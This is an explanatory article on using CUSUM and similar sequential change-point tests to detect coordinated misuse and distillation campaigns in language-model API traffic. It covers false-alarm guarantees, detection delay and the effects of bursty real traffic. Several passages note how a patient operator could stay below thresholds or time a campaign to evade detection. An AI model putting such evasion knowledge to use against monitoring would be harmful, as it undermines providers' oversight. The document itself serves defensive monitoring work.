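# CUSUM and related change-point tests for detecting coordinated misuse in AI model API traffic, and how far their false-alarm guarantees hold

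## What a change-point test does and what an API provider can measure

A change-point test is a statistical procedure that takes measurements one at a time and raises an alarm when the process producing them seems to have changed. Factories used such tests first. Walter Shewhart drew control charts for telephone equipment at Bell Labs in the 1920s, and in 1954 E. S. Page published CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), which adds up small pieces of evidence of a change until the total crosses a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), lists later uses in power grids, epidemics, seismology and internet traffic.

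A newer candidate for change-point testing is the traffic that reaches a large language model through its application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to the model and get answers back. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run such APIs, and some of their customers misrepresent themselves. In a coordinated misuse campaign, one operator spreads prohibited use of a model over many accounts or sessions. One kind is illicit distillation, the covert, unauthorised collection of a model's outputs on a large scale to train another model.

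### One stream, hour by hour

Suppose a provider counts the requests each hour that ask its model to write out its reasoning step by step. The counts in time order form a stream. They normally average 200, but from 3 a.m. one Tuesday they average 210. These numbers are assumptions, as is the Poisson model used with them, in which requests arrive independently and the variance of a count equals its mean.

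A rise from 200 to 210 requests an hour is hard to notice in any single hour, because hourly counts ordinarily vary by about 14 in either direction. Over twenty-four hours, the excess comes to 240 requests on an expected 4,800. The standard deviation of a day's total is about 69, so the excess is about three and a half standard deviations. A test that adds up the hours can therefore help determine whether traffic has changed and since when, which the latest count alone cannot reveal.

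The baseline is the distribution a stream follows when no campaign is under way, here the scatter of hourly counts around 200. The change-point is the unknown time at which that distribution changes, here three o'clock on Tuesday. Statisticians treat the alarm as a stopping time, which means that the decision to raise it at hour *n* can depend only on the counts up to hour *n*. An economist dating the start of last year's recession, by contrast, can use data from after it began.

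A false alarm is one raised when no change has occurred. The usual measure of how often false alarms occur is the average run length (ARL), the expected time until a false alarm if no change ever happens. It is written E∞[τ], where τ is the time of the alarm and the subscript means that the change never comes. Xie and colleagues call its reciprocal the false-alarm rate. Because the ARL is an average, a false alarm can come much sooner. If false alarms come at a steady rate, a test with an ARL of 1,000 hours has roughly a 15% chance of raising one in its first week.

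Detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to the statistician Gary Lorden, recommends averaging this delay only over cases where the test raised no alarm before the change, because an early false alarm should not count as a quick detection.

Raising the CUSUM threshold lengthens the ARL but also the detection delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that has a standard deviation of one and a mean that rises from zero to 0.1 at sample 500, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. With a threshold of 2, it raised an alarm 60 samples after the change, which would be two and a half days on an hourly stream. That delay comes from a single run and is shorter than average. A rough calculation for the same shift and threshold puts the average delay above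 200 samples.

The classical theory assumes that measurements are independent and stationary. Independence means that knowing one measurement doesn't help predict the next, which is true of coin tosses but not of daily temperatures. Stationarity means that the distribution doesn't change over time. A restaurant's daily customer count isn't stationary if Fridays are always busier. The calculation above depends on both assumptions. Suppose busy hours come in runs, so that the standard deviation of a day's total is twice what the Poisson model predicts. The same excess of 240 requests is then only 1.7 standard deviations, and a day that far above average occurs about once a month even without a campaign.

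### What a provider can turn into a stream

A provider can most simply monitor request counts, for the whole platform or for one model or region. Token counts are nearly as easy to monitor (a token is a word or piece of a word, and providers bill by the token). A practitioner's blog, tianpan.co (2026), points out that API logs record each request's key, model, input and output tokens, and latency, and suggests running CUSUM on the rate of token use. The advice is for security teams at companies that buy access to models, but a provider has the same fields across all its customers.

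An API provider can also monitor the stream of new account registrations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes reseller networks that replace each banned account with a new one, so banning a campaign's accounts should lead to new registrations.

A provider could also track scores from a classifier, a model that rates requests or conversations for signs of misuse. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a suspicion scale from 0 to 1. The provider could follow the hourly average score or the share of requests above a cut-off. The classifier need not be very accurate, because steady errors become part of the baseline. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on its tool for sorting conversations by topic, reports that the company's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat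 statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Those mistakes would stay in the baseline of a test on the flagged share as long as interest in the game stayed level, but a new rulebook might well increase them enough to cause a false alarm.

Topic sorting lets the provider watch the share of requests that falls in one topic cluster. A small increase is much easier to detect there than in all traffic combined. In the example, ten extra requests an hour stood out within a day against a background of 200. Against a background of a million requests an hour across all topics (again an assumed figure, with the same Poisson model), the same ten would take nearly fourteen years to build up equal evidence. Using a share instead of a count also removes some of the daily rhythm, since the share does not change when all topics rise in proportion at noon. Some rhythm remains because people awake at noon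 may ask about different things from people awake at four in the morning.

With scores and clusters, however, the provider has to keep its method of scoring and clustering fixed. If its engineers recluster the conversations each week, this week's cluster may not contain the same kinds of conversation as last week's. Classifiers change too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company strengthened its distillation classifiers alongside the launch of its Fable 5 model. An update like that can make scores jump on a day when no customer has changed behaviour. A change-point test would correctly detect the jump, but the alarm would not help the provider find misuse.

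### Many accounts, one campaign

Suppose the ten extra requests an hour come from 240 accounts, each sending one request a day. No account is behaving unusually, and the requests themselves may be ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write such a prompt, and it became evidence of distillation only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Clio* describes a similar case that did not involve distillation, in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company removed the accounts after investigating them as a group.

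In a laboratory setting, Brown and colleagues built an attack that splits a hacking task into innocent-looking pieces for separate accounts. They argue that a monitor which scores one transcript at a time cannot detect misuse that exists only in the aggregate. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports a similar result for distillation. A monitor that pooled the accounts caught most of the unsophisticated campaigns, while monitors on single accounts caught practically none. But the paper warns that the pooled monitor detects a coordinated shift in topic, not theft as such. A customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts can therefore be mistaken for a distiller.

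So an alarm on a pooled stream can justify an inquiry but is rarely enough to settle it, because the alarm gives a time without identifying the accounts involved. Investigators can identify them, or a cross-account monitor can, by judging related requests from different accounts together. Anthropic follows a similar approach with Clio. Authorised staff review suspicious clusters, and the company takes no automatic action based on the clusters alone.

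Correctly flagging a single request does little to stop a distiller, because the value of the answers lies in their volume. Detecting the campaign a week earlier deprives its operator of a week's data. Anthropic says it detected one of the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 while the traffic was still running, before the laboratory behind it had released the model it was training. Investigators can also use an estimated start date to look first at accounts that opened or changed their habits around then. CUSUM also estimates this date, because its statistic amounts to trying every possible starting time and keeping the one that fits the data best, as Xie and colleagues explain.

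None of this helps when a single answer could do the damage. The Clio paper acknowledges that a tool for finding patterns across many conversations is no use against one isolated case of extreme misuse, and an hourly count has the same limitation.

### Xie's argument for monitoring deployed models

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a short discussion piece written for *The American Statistician*, Yao Xie makes the general case for running such tests on language models. Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, also co-wrote the 2021 survey. She begins by observing that each interaction with a model in use depends on those before it, because users adapt to earlier responses, tools feed results back, and the company updates the model. As a result, whatever a developer verified before release may stop being true.

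Xie proposes reducing each interaction to a score Z_t and testing whether the scores have entered a new regime. The alarm time is the first *t* at which a statistic W_t, computed from Z_1 through Z_t, exceeds a threshold *b*. The operator chooses *b* to control false alarms under a reference regime. After an alarm the operator might recalibrate, audit, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature.

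In the simplest version, the scores follow one distribution, F₀, before the change and another, F₁, after it. Xie acknowledges that for interactions with language models, the more relevant event may be a change in the conditional distribution of the score, meaning the distribution expected given the past. For example, a count of 400 at 10 a.m. on a Monday may be what earlier Mondays predict, while the same count at 4 a.m. on a Sunday may be alarming. A test for this kind of change uses the difference between the forecast and the actual count.

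Someone has to supply the forecast, which requires knowing how traffic depends on its own past. That is much harder to know than average traffic. If the forecast misjudges ordinary traffic, the gaps between forecast and observed traffic will drift or cluster even when no campaign is under way, and the ARL guarantee will not hold.

The piece contains no data or experiments. The scores Xie has in mind describe the AI system's calibration (whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy), refusals and safety, and misuse appears only in a passing mention of "adversarial usage patterns". It is reasonable to extend the argument to misuse campaigns, because the mathematics does not depend on what the score measures. However, the mathematics does not account for a campaign operator who may be deliberately keeping the score below the threshold, a problem that does not arise when a model drifts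 out of calibration.

### What providers have published

There is little direct evidence on this. Other work applies change-point tests to language models, but to different data streams. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) runs CUSUM along the tokens of a single prompt to find where an attacker has attached text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes monitoring by outsiders, who queried 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months to detect changes in the models behind them. They had no ground truth to calibrate against, and they reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They chose that threshold to be cautious, rather than deriving it from a target ARL.

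The companies describe their defences in broader terms. In February 2026, Anthropic listed classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Its September report also mentions account metadata, identity checks and attributing suspicious accounts to a specific organisation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says Google's systems recognised a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts "in real time", but does not say how. Google has since mentioned classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts.

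Microsoft comes closest to describing a test over time. According to its documentation for the Azure OpenAI Service, the system scores how often and how severely harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, and trends affect the score. Microsoft calls the method "algorithms and heuristics" and kept that phrase in a later version of its data-privacy page.

None of these accounts mentions CUSUM or any other sequential test. The page announcing OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions no detection method, but it is only a summary, and the case studies are in a separate report. These omissions are weak evidence that companies don't use such tests. A company running CUSUM on its sign-ups would have good reason not to disclose it, since an operator who knew the threshold could try to stay under it.

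The error figures that do circulate are of a different kind. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which also notes that providers do not explain their coordination tools, cites classifiers that ban distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The two hours are the detection delay for one account. A false-positive rate is the share of benign items (requests, conversations or accounts) that a system flags and, unlike an ARL, does not measure the time between false alarms. If a provider checked 100,000 benign accounts a day (an assumed number), a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 wrong flags every day, whereas an ARL of one year on a single platform-wide stream would mean about one false alarm a year.

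## CUSUM on a stable stream: the false-alarm guarantee and its price in delay

CUSUM guarantees a minimum ARL. The short proof assumes only that the measurements are independent and that the provider knows their baseline distribution. Real API traffic may meet neither condition, but how the guarantee works and how much it delays detection are easiest to see in an idealised stream that meets both.

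### Scoring each measurement

Suppose the provider knows two distributions: f₀, which the stream follows at baseline, and f₁, which it would follow during a campaign. Each new measurement x then gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

The score is positive when x is more probable during a campaign than at baseline, and negative when less probable. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 0.7 means x is about twice as probable during a campaign as at baseline. If the measurements are independent, the ratios for successive hours multiply, so the scores add.

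After the change, the average score per measurement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] dx

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between two distributions is zero if they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Before the change, the average score is −D(f₀‖f₁), which is negative. A sum of scores therefore tends to fall at baseline and rise during a campaign.

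The scores have a simple form when the stream is normally distributed and a campaign raises its mean without changing its spread. If z is the measurement's distance above the baseline mean and δ is the size of the rise, both in standard deviations, the score is δ(z − δ/2) and the divergence is δ²/2. For a rise of one standard deviation, the score is z − 0.5. Quality engineers call the 0.5 the allowance, k.

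A plain sum of these scores would make a poor alarm. At baseline it loses half a point an hour on average, so after thirty quiet days it would stand near −360. A campaign that added half a point an hour would need another thirty days just to bring the sum back to zero. Page's test avoids this by tracking how far the sum has risen above its lowest point so far. The provider can compute that height from the previous hour's value and the new score alone:

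W₀ = 0, and Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log [ f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) ])

The alarm comes the first time Wₙ reaches a threshold h.

### Eight hours by hand

The counts below are invented. We assume that hourly requests are normally distributed with a baseline mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 14, and that the test is designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation, to 214. The threshold is 5.

| Hour | Requests | Standard deviations above 200 | Score | Plain sum | W |
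|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 193 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 186 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 221 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 207 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 235 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 214 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 228 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

W reaches 5 in hour 8 and sets off the alarm, even though the busiest hour was only two and a half standard deviations above average. The plain sum is then 3, up from its lowest point of −2 in hour 3, and the difference of 5 equals W.

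CUSUM estimates the start as the hour after W was last zero, here hour 4. This estimate can be well off. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, runs the same test on simulated data whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation. The alarm comes quickly, at the twelfth observation, but W was last zero at the first, so the estimated start is the second, six observations too early. An investigator who trusted such an estimate would waste time on accounts opened before the campaign began.

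The reset to zero comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s to choose between two hypotheses with as little data as possible. The test adds up the same scores and stops when the total reaches either an upper threshold, which favours f₁, or a lower one, which favours f₀. Page proposed starting a new test whenever the last one favoured the baseline, and raising the alarm the first time one favoured the change. With the lower threshold at zero, this is CUSUM. In the table, one test ends in hour 2, another ends in hour 3, and the third runs from hour 4 to the alarm. According to *Change Detection Algorithms*, another textbook chapter, Page chose zero by intuition, and later authors proved that it was the best choice.

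### Why the ARL is at least e^h

With independent data and a known f₀, CUSUM's ARL is at least e^h. A betting argument shows why.

Suppose the provider bets one new dollar at the start of every hour that a campaign is beginning then. Each hour, the provider's total, including the new dollar, is multiplied by f₁(x)/f₀(x). If no campaign is under way, the average multiplier is ∫ f₀(x) · f₁(x)/f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1. The bets are therefore fair, so after n hours the provider has staked n dollars and expects to hold n dollars.

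Choosing when to stop doesn't make a fair game profitable, so the expected holding at the alarm equals the expected number of dollars staked. That number is the expected number of hours until the alarm, which is the ARL. When W reaches h, the dollar staked at the start of the current climb has grown to at least e^h, so the total holding is at least e^h, and therefore the ARL is too.

Lorden (1971) proved the same bound differently in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. He considered a test whose probability of ever raising an alarm on baseline data is at most α. If the provider starts a new copy of that test every hour and stops at the first alarm from any copy, the ARL is at least 1/α. For Wald's test with no lower threshold, α is at most e^(−h). CUSUM is equivalent to running all the copies of that test at once, so its ARL is at least e^h.

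The betting argument holds even if f₁ is wrong, because the average multiplier is 1 for any f₁. A provider that misjudges the size of the campaign therefore keeps the false-alarm guarantee but detects the campaign more slowly. A wrong f₀ is more serious because the bets are no longer fair, and the holding can grow even without a campaign. This may happen on measured traffic to language models.

### What a longer ARL costs

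Once a campaign starts, W climbs by D(f₁‖f₀) per measurement on average, so it reaches the threshold h after roughly h / D(f₁‖f₀) measurements. If the provider sets h to the logarithm of the ARL it wants, the delay is about log(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀).

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. In the assumed stream, Poisson counts rise from 200 to 210 requests an hour, which gives a divergence of 210 log(210/200) − 10, or about 0.246 per hour. For an ARL of at least one year (8,760 hours), h is 9.08 and the delay is about 37 hours. For ten years, the delay is about 46 hours, only nine hours longer.

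Small campaigns take much longer to detect, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the shift. If traffic rises only to 205, the divergence is about 0.062 per hour, and with an ARL of one year the delay grows to about 146 hours, or six days. Halving the campaign's hourly rate roughly quadruples the delay, so the operator collects about 730 answers before the alarm instead of 370, even though the provider has retuned the test to the smaller campaign. A better threshold won't remove this advantage for a patient distiller.

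### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

No test can have the shortest average delay for every possible change-point while meeting a given ARL. Lorden dealt with this by judging each test on its worst case. For an alarm time T and a last pre-change hour ν, his measure is the largest value, over all ν and all possible histories up to ν, of

E_ν[ (T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_ν ]

where (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, counted as zero if the alarm came before the change. For CUSUM the worst history is one that leaves W at zero, since W must then climb the whole way to h. This criterion is pessimistic for a machine that wears out at a random moment. For misuse it is more reasonable, because an operator who somehow learned the value of W would launch when it was zero.

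Lorden proved that, as the required ARL grows, no test can have a worst-case delay appreciably shorter than log(ARL) / D(f₁‖f₀), and that CUSUM achieves this delay. The proof assumes independent measurements, with one known distribution before the change and another after it, and a positive, finite divergence between the two. Because the result is asymptotic, it doesn't rule out another test having a shorter worst-case delay at an ARL of, say, 500 hours.

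In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that, under the same assumptions about the data, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for any required ARL, provided that its threshold makes its ARL exactly equal to that requirement. A provider that sets h from the e^h bound will usually overshoot the required ARL and so take longer than necessary to detect a change.

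Both theorems take f₁ as given, so neither covers an operator who chooses how large the campaign will be. Lorden partly addressed this for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. His extended test tries every shift size above some minimum and keeps whichever fits the data best. It still achieves the shortest possible delay in the limit, whatever the true shift, but it requires more computation and a somewhat higher threshold, and the provider must still know f₀.

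Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* proposed a milder criterion that replaces the worst history with an average one. Xie and colleagues note that CUSUM is optimal in the limit under this criterion too. As *Beyond boundaries* recounts, Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that Lorden's limit on the delay also holds for some streams whose measurements are not independent, as long as the average log-likelihood ratio after the change settles to a positive number. To use that result, the provider would need to know how each measurement depends on the earlier ones.

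### The standard example

Textbooks often illustrate CUSUM with a rise of one standard deviation, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the settings used in the table above. The designer chooses all three and assumes that the measurements are normally distributed. The guarantee gives an ARL of at least e⁵, or 148 measurements, but the true ARL is much larger.

Statisticians have no exact formula for that figure. They can compute it by solving an integral equation numerically, as *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) explains, or use an approximation. David Siegmund published a convenient one in 1985, and *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts it mainly because it is simple:

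ARL ≈ (exp(−2Db) + 2Db − 1) / (2D²), where D = mean − k and b = h + 1.166

Here D, written without brackets, is the average hourly drift of the score, not the divergence. The added 1.166 corrects for W moving in jumps and usually landing beyond a boundary instead of exactly on it.

At baseline the mean is 0, so D is −0.5. With h = 5, b is 6.166, and the expected number of observations before a false alarm is (exp(6.166) − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 938. During the campaign the mean is 1, so D is +0.5, and the expected number of observations before a genuine alarm is (exp(−6.166) + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 10.3. On an hourly stream, this means one false alarm every 39 days on average and a detection delay of about ten hours. The delay is a worst case in Lorden's sense because W starts at zero in the formula.

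For the same settings, a table published by the software company SAS lists a numerically computed ARL of 930.89 and a delay of 10.38. Siegmund's approximation is within 1% of both.

The e^h bound is too low by a factor of about six in this example. In the betting argument, it includes only the dollar that is worth most at the moment of the alarm, although dollars staked an hour or two earlier or later are usually worth nearly as much. The gap widens when each measurement provides little evidence, because many neighbouring starting times then fit almost equally well. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and a threshold of 2 on the log-likelihood scale, the bound is 7 samples, while Siegmund's formula gives about 1,040.

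A provider that used the bound anyway would get a guarantee that doesn't depend on an approximation, with only a modest increase in delay. To guarantee an ARL of at least 938 hours, it would set h to 6.84. By Siegmund's formula, its ARL would then be about 6,000 hours and its delay 14 hours instead of 10.3.

The SAS table also gives the delays for campaigns larger or smaller than the provider planned for. With the allowance at 0.5 and the threshold at 5, the average delay is 4 measurements for a shift of two standard deviations, 38 for half a standard deviation and 142 for a quarter. In the last case the shift is smaller than the allowance, so W still drifts downward during the campaign and reaches the threshold only by chance. Lowering the allowance to 0.25 and raising the threshold to 8 cuts the delay for the quarter-deviation shift from 142 to 84, but the ARL falls from 931 to 737 and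 the delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises slightly, to 11.4.

A moderate error in the size of rise the test is designed for adds little delay. The assumed rise from 200 to 210 requests is about 0.71 standard deviations, and the standard settings would detect it after 19 hours on average. A test designed for exactly that rise, with the same ARL, would detect it about one hour sooner.

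### Other rules for the same job

Shewhart's chart, the oldest of the alternatives, uses only the latest measurement and typically raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average in which older measurements count for less. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares versions of these tests that detect both rises and falls, which halves CUSUM's ARL to 465. For a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM takes 10.38 measurements on average and an EWMA with the same ARL takes 10.36. Shewhart's chart takes 43.89, even though its ARL is shorter, at 370. For a shift of three standard deviations, Shewhart's chart is the fastest, at 2.00 against 2.36 for the EWMA and 2.57 for CUSUM, so practitioners often run it alongside CUSUM. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule is more similar to CUSUM. In the betting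 picture, it raises the alarm when the total holding reaches a threshold, whereas CUSUM raises it when the holding from any single dollar does. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) found CUSUM better on Lorden's worst-case measure, as theory predicts. Shiryaev-Roberts does better when the change comes long after monitoring began, which is arguably the usual situation for an API that has run for years. For a provider, the choice among CUSUM, EWMA and Shiryaev-Roberts probably matters less than getting the baseline right.

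### How soon a false alarm can come

CUSUM carries forward only its current value, which at baseline keeps returning to zero and restarting the test. False alarms therefore come at a nearly constant rate, and the waiting time for one is approximately exponential. With an ARL of 938 hours, the chance of a false alarm within 30 days is about 1 − exp(−720/938), or 54%. The median wait is about 27 days, and the chance of a false alarm on the first day is 2.5%.

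Other tests can have the same ARL and behave much worse. A rule that ignores the data, raises an alarm in the first hour with probability 90%, and otherwise waits until hour 9,371 also has an ARL of 938 hours. Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a requirement on the ARL constrains only the mean, so false alarms can still bunch near the start. CUSUM avoids the extreme version of this problem. Ramdas shows that procedures built on e-detectors, a class of monitoring statistics that includes CUSUM, have at most a probability t/b of a false alarm by time t, where b is the guaranteed ARL. With b = 148, the chance on the first day is at most 16%. This bound is far above the estimated 2.5%, but it is low enough to exclude a rule like the one above.

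A common modification of CUSUM does move some false alarms towards the start. After an alarm, engineers sometimes restart W at h/2 instead of zero, in case their repair didn't work. A provider might do the same after banning a campaign's accounts, since the operator may return with new ones. For the two-sided version of the standard example, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a delay of 6.35 measurements with this head start instead of 10.38, while the ARL drops only from 465 to 430. But that 7.5% drop implies that roughly one restart in thirteen leads to a false alarm almost immediately, before W has fallen back to zero. These early false alarms can't be seen from the ARL alone, but a team that has just finished an investigation would surely notice them.

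A provider can set the threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm over a particular period. Cutting that chance from 54% to 5% over any 30 days requires an ARL of about 14,000 hours, or 1.6 years. Siegmund's formula gives a threshold of about 7.7 for that ARL, which increases the detection delay from 10.3 hours to 15.7. These figures assume hourly, independent, normally distributed measurements and a shift of one standard deviation.

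### Capping the chance of any false alarm

A stricter requirement would limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, say to 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Ramdas contrasts this with the ARL, which can be long even for a test that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. CUSUM is such a test at any threshold if the baseline leaves some chance of a positive score, because under unlimited monitoring each return to zero gives it another opportunity to cross the threshold.

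A single run of Wald's test with no lower threshold meets such a cap. With an upper threshold of 5, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most e^(−5), or 0.7%. But the test uses the plain sum, which sinks to about −360 in a month and takes another month to recover, so it works well only if the campaign begins when the monitoring does.

The provider could instead start a new test every hour and give each one a smaller share of the 5% than the last. If the test that starts in hour n gets 1/(n(n + 1)) of the 5%, the shares add up to the full 5%. After a year, though, each new test would need a threshold of about 21 and would take about 42 hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation. After ten years it would take about 52 hours, and the delay would keep growing. A plain CUSUM with a guaranteed ARL of one year takes about 18 hours to detect the same shift, however long it has been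 running.

The right requirement depends on what the alarm triggers. If it automatically cut off a region's access to the model, even one false alarm might be too many, and the provider might accept the slower test. If it only sends an analyst to look at a cluster of accounts, a false alarm takes up a few hours of the analyst's time, and the provider can use the ARL to estimate roughly how often to expect one.

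## Measured traffic to language models, and what it does to the false-alarm rate

That estimate is right only if ordinary traffic follows the assumed baseline. Since 2024 several groups have published logs of real requests to language models, and the traffic in them doesn't fit the textbook assumptions. Average traffic changes with the hour and the season, requests arrive in bursts, and busy periods tend to last. Moderate departures of these kinds cut the ARL in the standard example from 938 hours (about 39 days) to between one and six days.

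### The public traces

Engineers publish these logs, which they call traces, to help one another design faster servers. A trace typically lists when each request arrived, which model it went to and how many tokens it used, but not the text.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2024) released an early traffic trace in *BurstGPT*. It covers 10.31 million requests over 213 days to a regional service with more than 3,000 users, built on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Chat traffic rose in working hours and fell at night and on weekends. API traffic had no such pattern and came in irregular, dense bursts, which the paper suggests were automated. A distiller would normally use the API, so a test would have to handle this irregular traffic.

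The usual measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Poisson traffic has a CV of 1, and a higher value means clumps of requests separated by lulls. Wang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the gaps in each twenty-minute period. A gamma distribution with shape parameter α has a CV of 1/√α, so an α of 0.25 would mean a CV of 2. They found that α varied sharply within a single working day.

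*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study from Alibaba Cloud, covers 3.54 billion requests to 12 models over four months. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning, most steeply for a code-completion model. The CV was often above 1, but it differed between models and changed over time. The largest general-purpose model had bursty traffic all Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic on Thursday and Friday. A role-playing model had no bursts during the day studied, and traffic to two reasoning models was close to Poisson.

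In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.48 billion requests over four months on a global marketplace for computing power. They describe arrivals as non-stationary and bursty. Even in the steadiest group of models, the busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of an hour's requests. Request volume had no pronounced daily cycle, which they attribute to customers being spread around the world. Burstiness did have a daily cycle, with the sharpest second-to-second fluctuations late at night.

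The largest of these traces, released by Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) in *A Year in LLM Serving*, covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of the hosting platform Chutes between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily volume rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then declined. Traffic followed daily and weekly cycles throughout and was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). Most models had a CV above 1.

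Smaller traces give similar results. Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Prism*, examined four traces from the providers Hyperbolic and Novita AI and the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, and report that the request rates of many models had a CV above 1. Katageri, Rani and Sengupta (2026), in *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, cite other work for a CV above 2.5 in production traces, but their own experiments use simulated traffic.

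None of these traces comes from the APIs that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run themselves. Chutes and the marketplace host openly available models that competitors also offer, so their customers can quickly leave for a lower price. That may make their traffic more volatile than Anthropic's. A daily cycle and bursts from automated software should appear almost anywhere, but the biggest US laboratories haven't published how large theirs are. The traces also don't mark which requests were misuse, so they can't show how quickly a test would have detected a campaign.

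The calculations below therefore use measured traffic only for the kinds of departure they consider. They assume the sizes of those departures and the stream itself, which has hourly counts averaging 200 with a standard deviation of 14. The test is the standard CUSUM, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the ARLs come from Siegmund's approximation.

| What ordinary traffic really does | ARL in hours |
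|---|---|
| Matches the assumed baseline | 938 |
| Has a mean 0.25 standard deviations higher | 142 |
| Has a mean 0.5 standard deviations higher | 38 |
| Has 1.5 times the assumed standard deviation | 72 |
| Has twice the assumed standard deviation | 27 |
| Repeats each hour's deviation once, so that it lasts two hours | 138 |
| Repeats each hour's deviation three times, so that it lasts four hours | 62 |

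### A mean that moves

The daily cycle and the slower changes over a year break the assumption of a constant mean. Suppose that ordinary traffic grows from 200 to 203.5 requests an hour, a quarter of a standard deviation, and the provider doesn't update its baseline. In Siegmund's formula, D (the average drift of the score) goes from −0.5 to 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while b stays at 6.166:

ARL ≈ (exp(2 × 0.25 × 6.166) − 2 × 0.25 × 6.166 − 1) / (2 × 0.25²) = (21.82 − 3.08 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 142 hours

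Traffic growth of less than 2% has raised the false-alarm rate from one every 39 days to one every six days. If traffic reaches 207 requests an hour, D is zero, the formula reduces to b², and the ARL is 38 hours. A table from the statistical software maker JMP gives nearly the same figures, 139 and 38, for the version of the test that detects both rises and falls.

These ARLs are the same as the average detection delays for campaigns of those sizes, because CUSUM can't distinguish a small campaign from ordinary growth of the same amount. To find a small campaign, a provider has to know its baseline with an error smaller than the campaign.

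Ordinary demand has to be forecast more precisely as the stream gets larger. Growth of half a standard deviation cuts the ARL from 938 hours to 38. With Poisson counts, that is 3.5% of traffic at 200 requests an hour, but only 0.05% at a million requests an hour, where the standard deviation is 1,000. No provider can forecast ordinary demand to within 0.05%.

A daily cycle raises the false-alarm rate far more. Suppose traffic swings smoothly by 20% either side of its average, from 160 requests an hour at the lowest to 240 at the peak. At the peak, the mean is almost three standard deviations above 200. A test that assumes a constant 200 would raise a false alarm every day, typically about five hours after traffic rises past its average and before it peaks. Providers can remove much of this effect by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, as public health agencies do with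 seasonal disease counts. But a weekly pattern learned in spring can't account for a rise and fall over the year like the one on Chutes.

Falling traffic, by contrast, delays detection. If ordinary traffic drops to 193 requests an hour and the provider still assumes 200, a campaign that adds 14 requests an hour raises the total to only 207. The test then takes 38 hours on average to detect the campaign, instead of about ten. False alarms also become rarer, so the provider might wrongly conclude that the test is working well.

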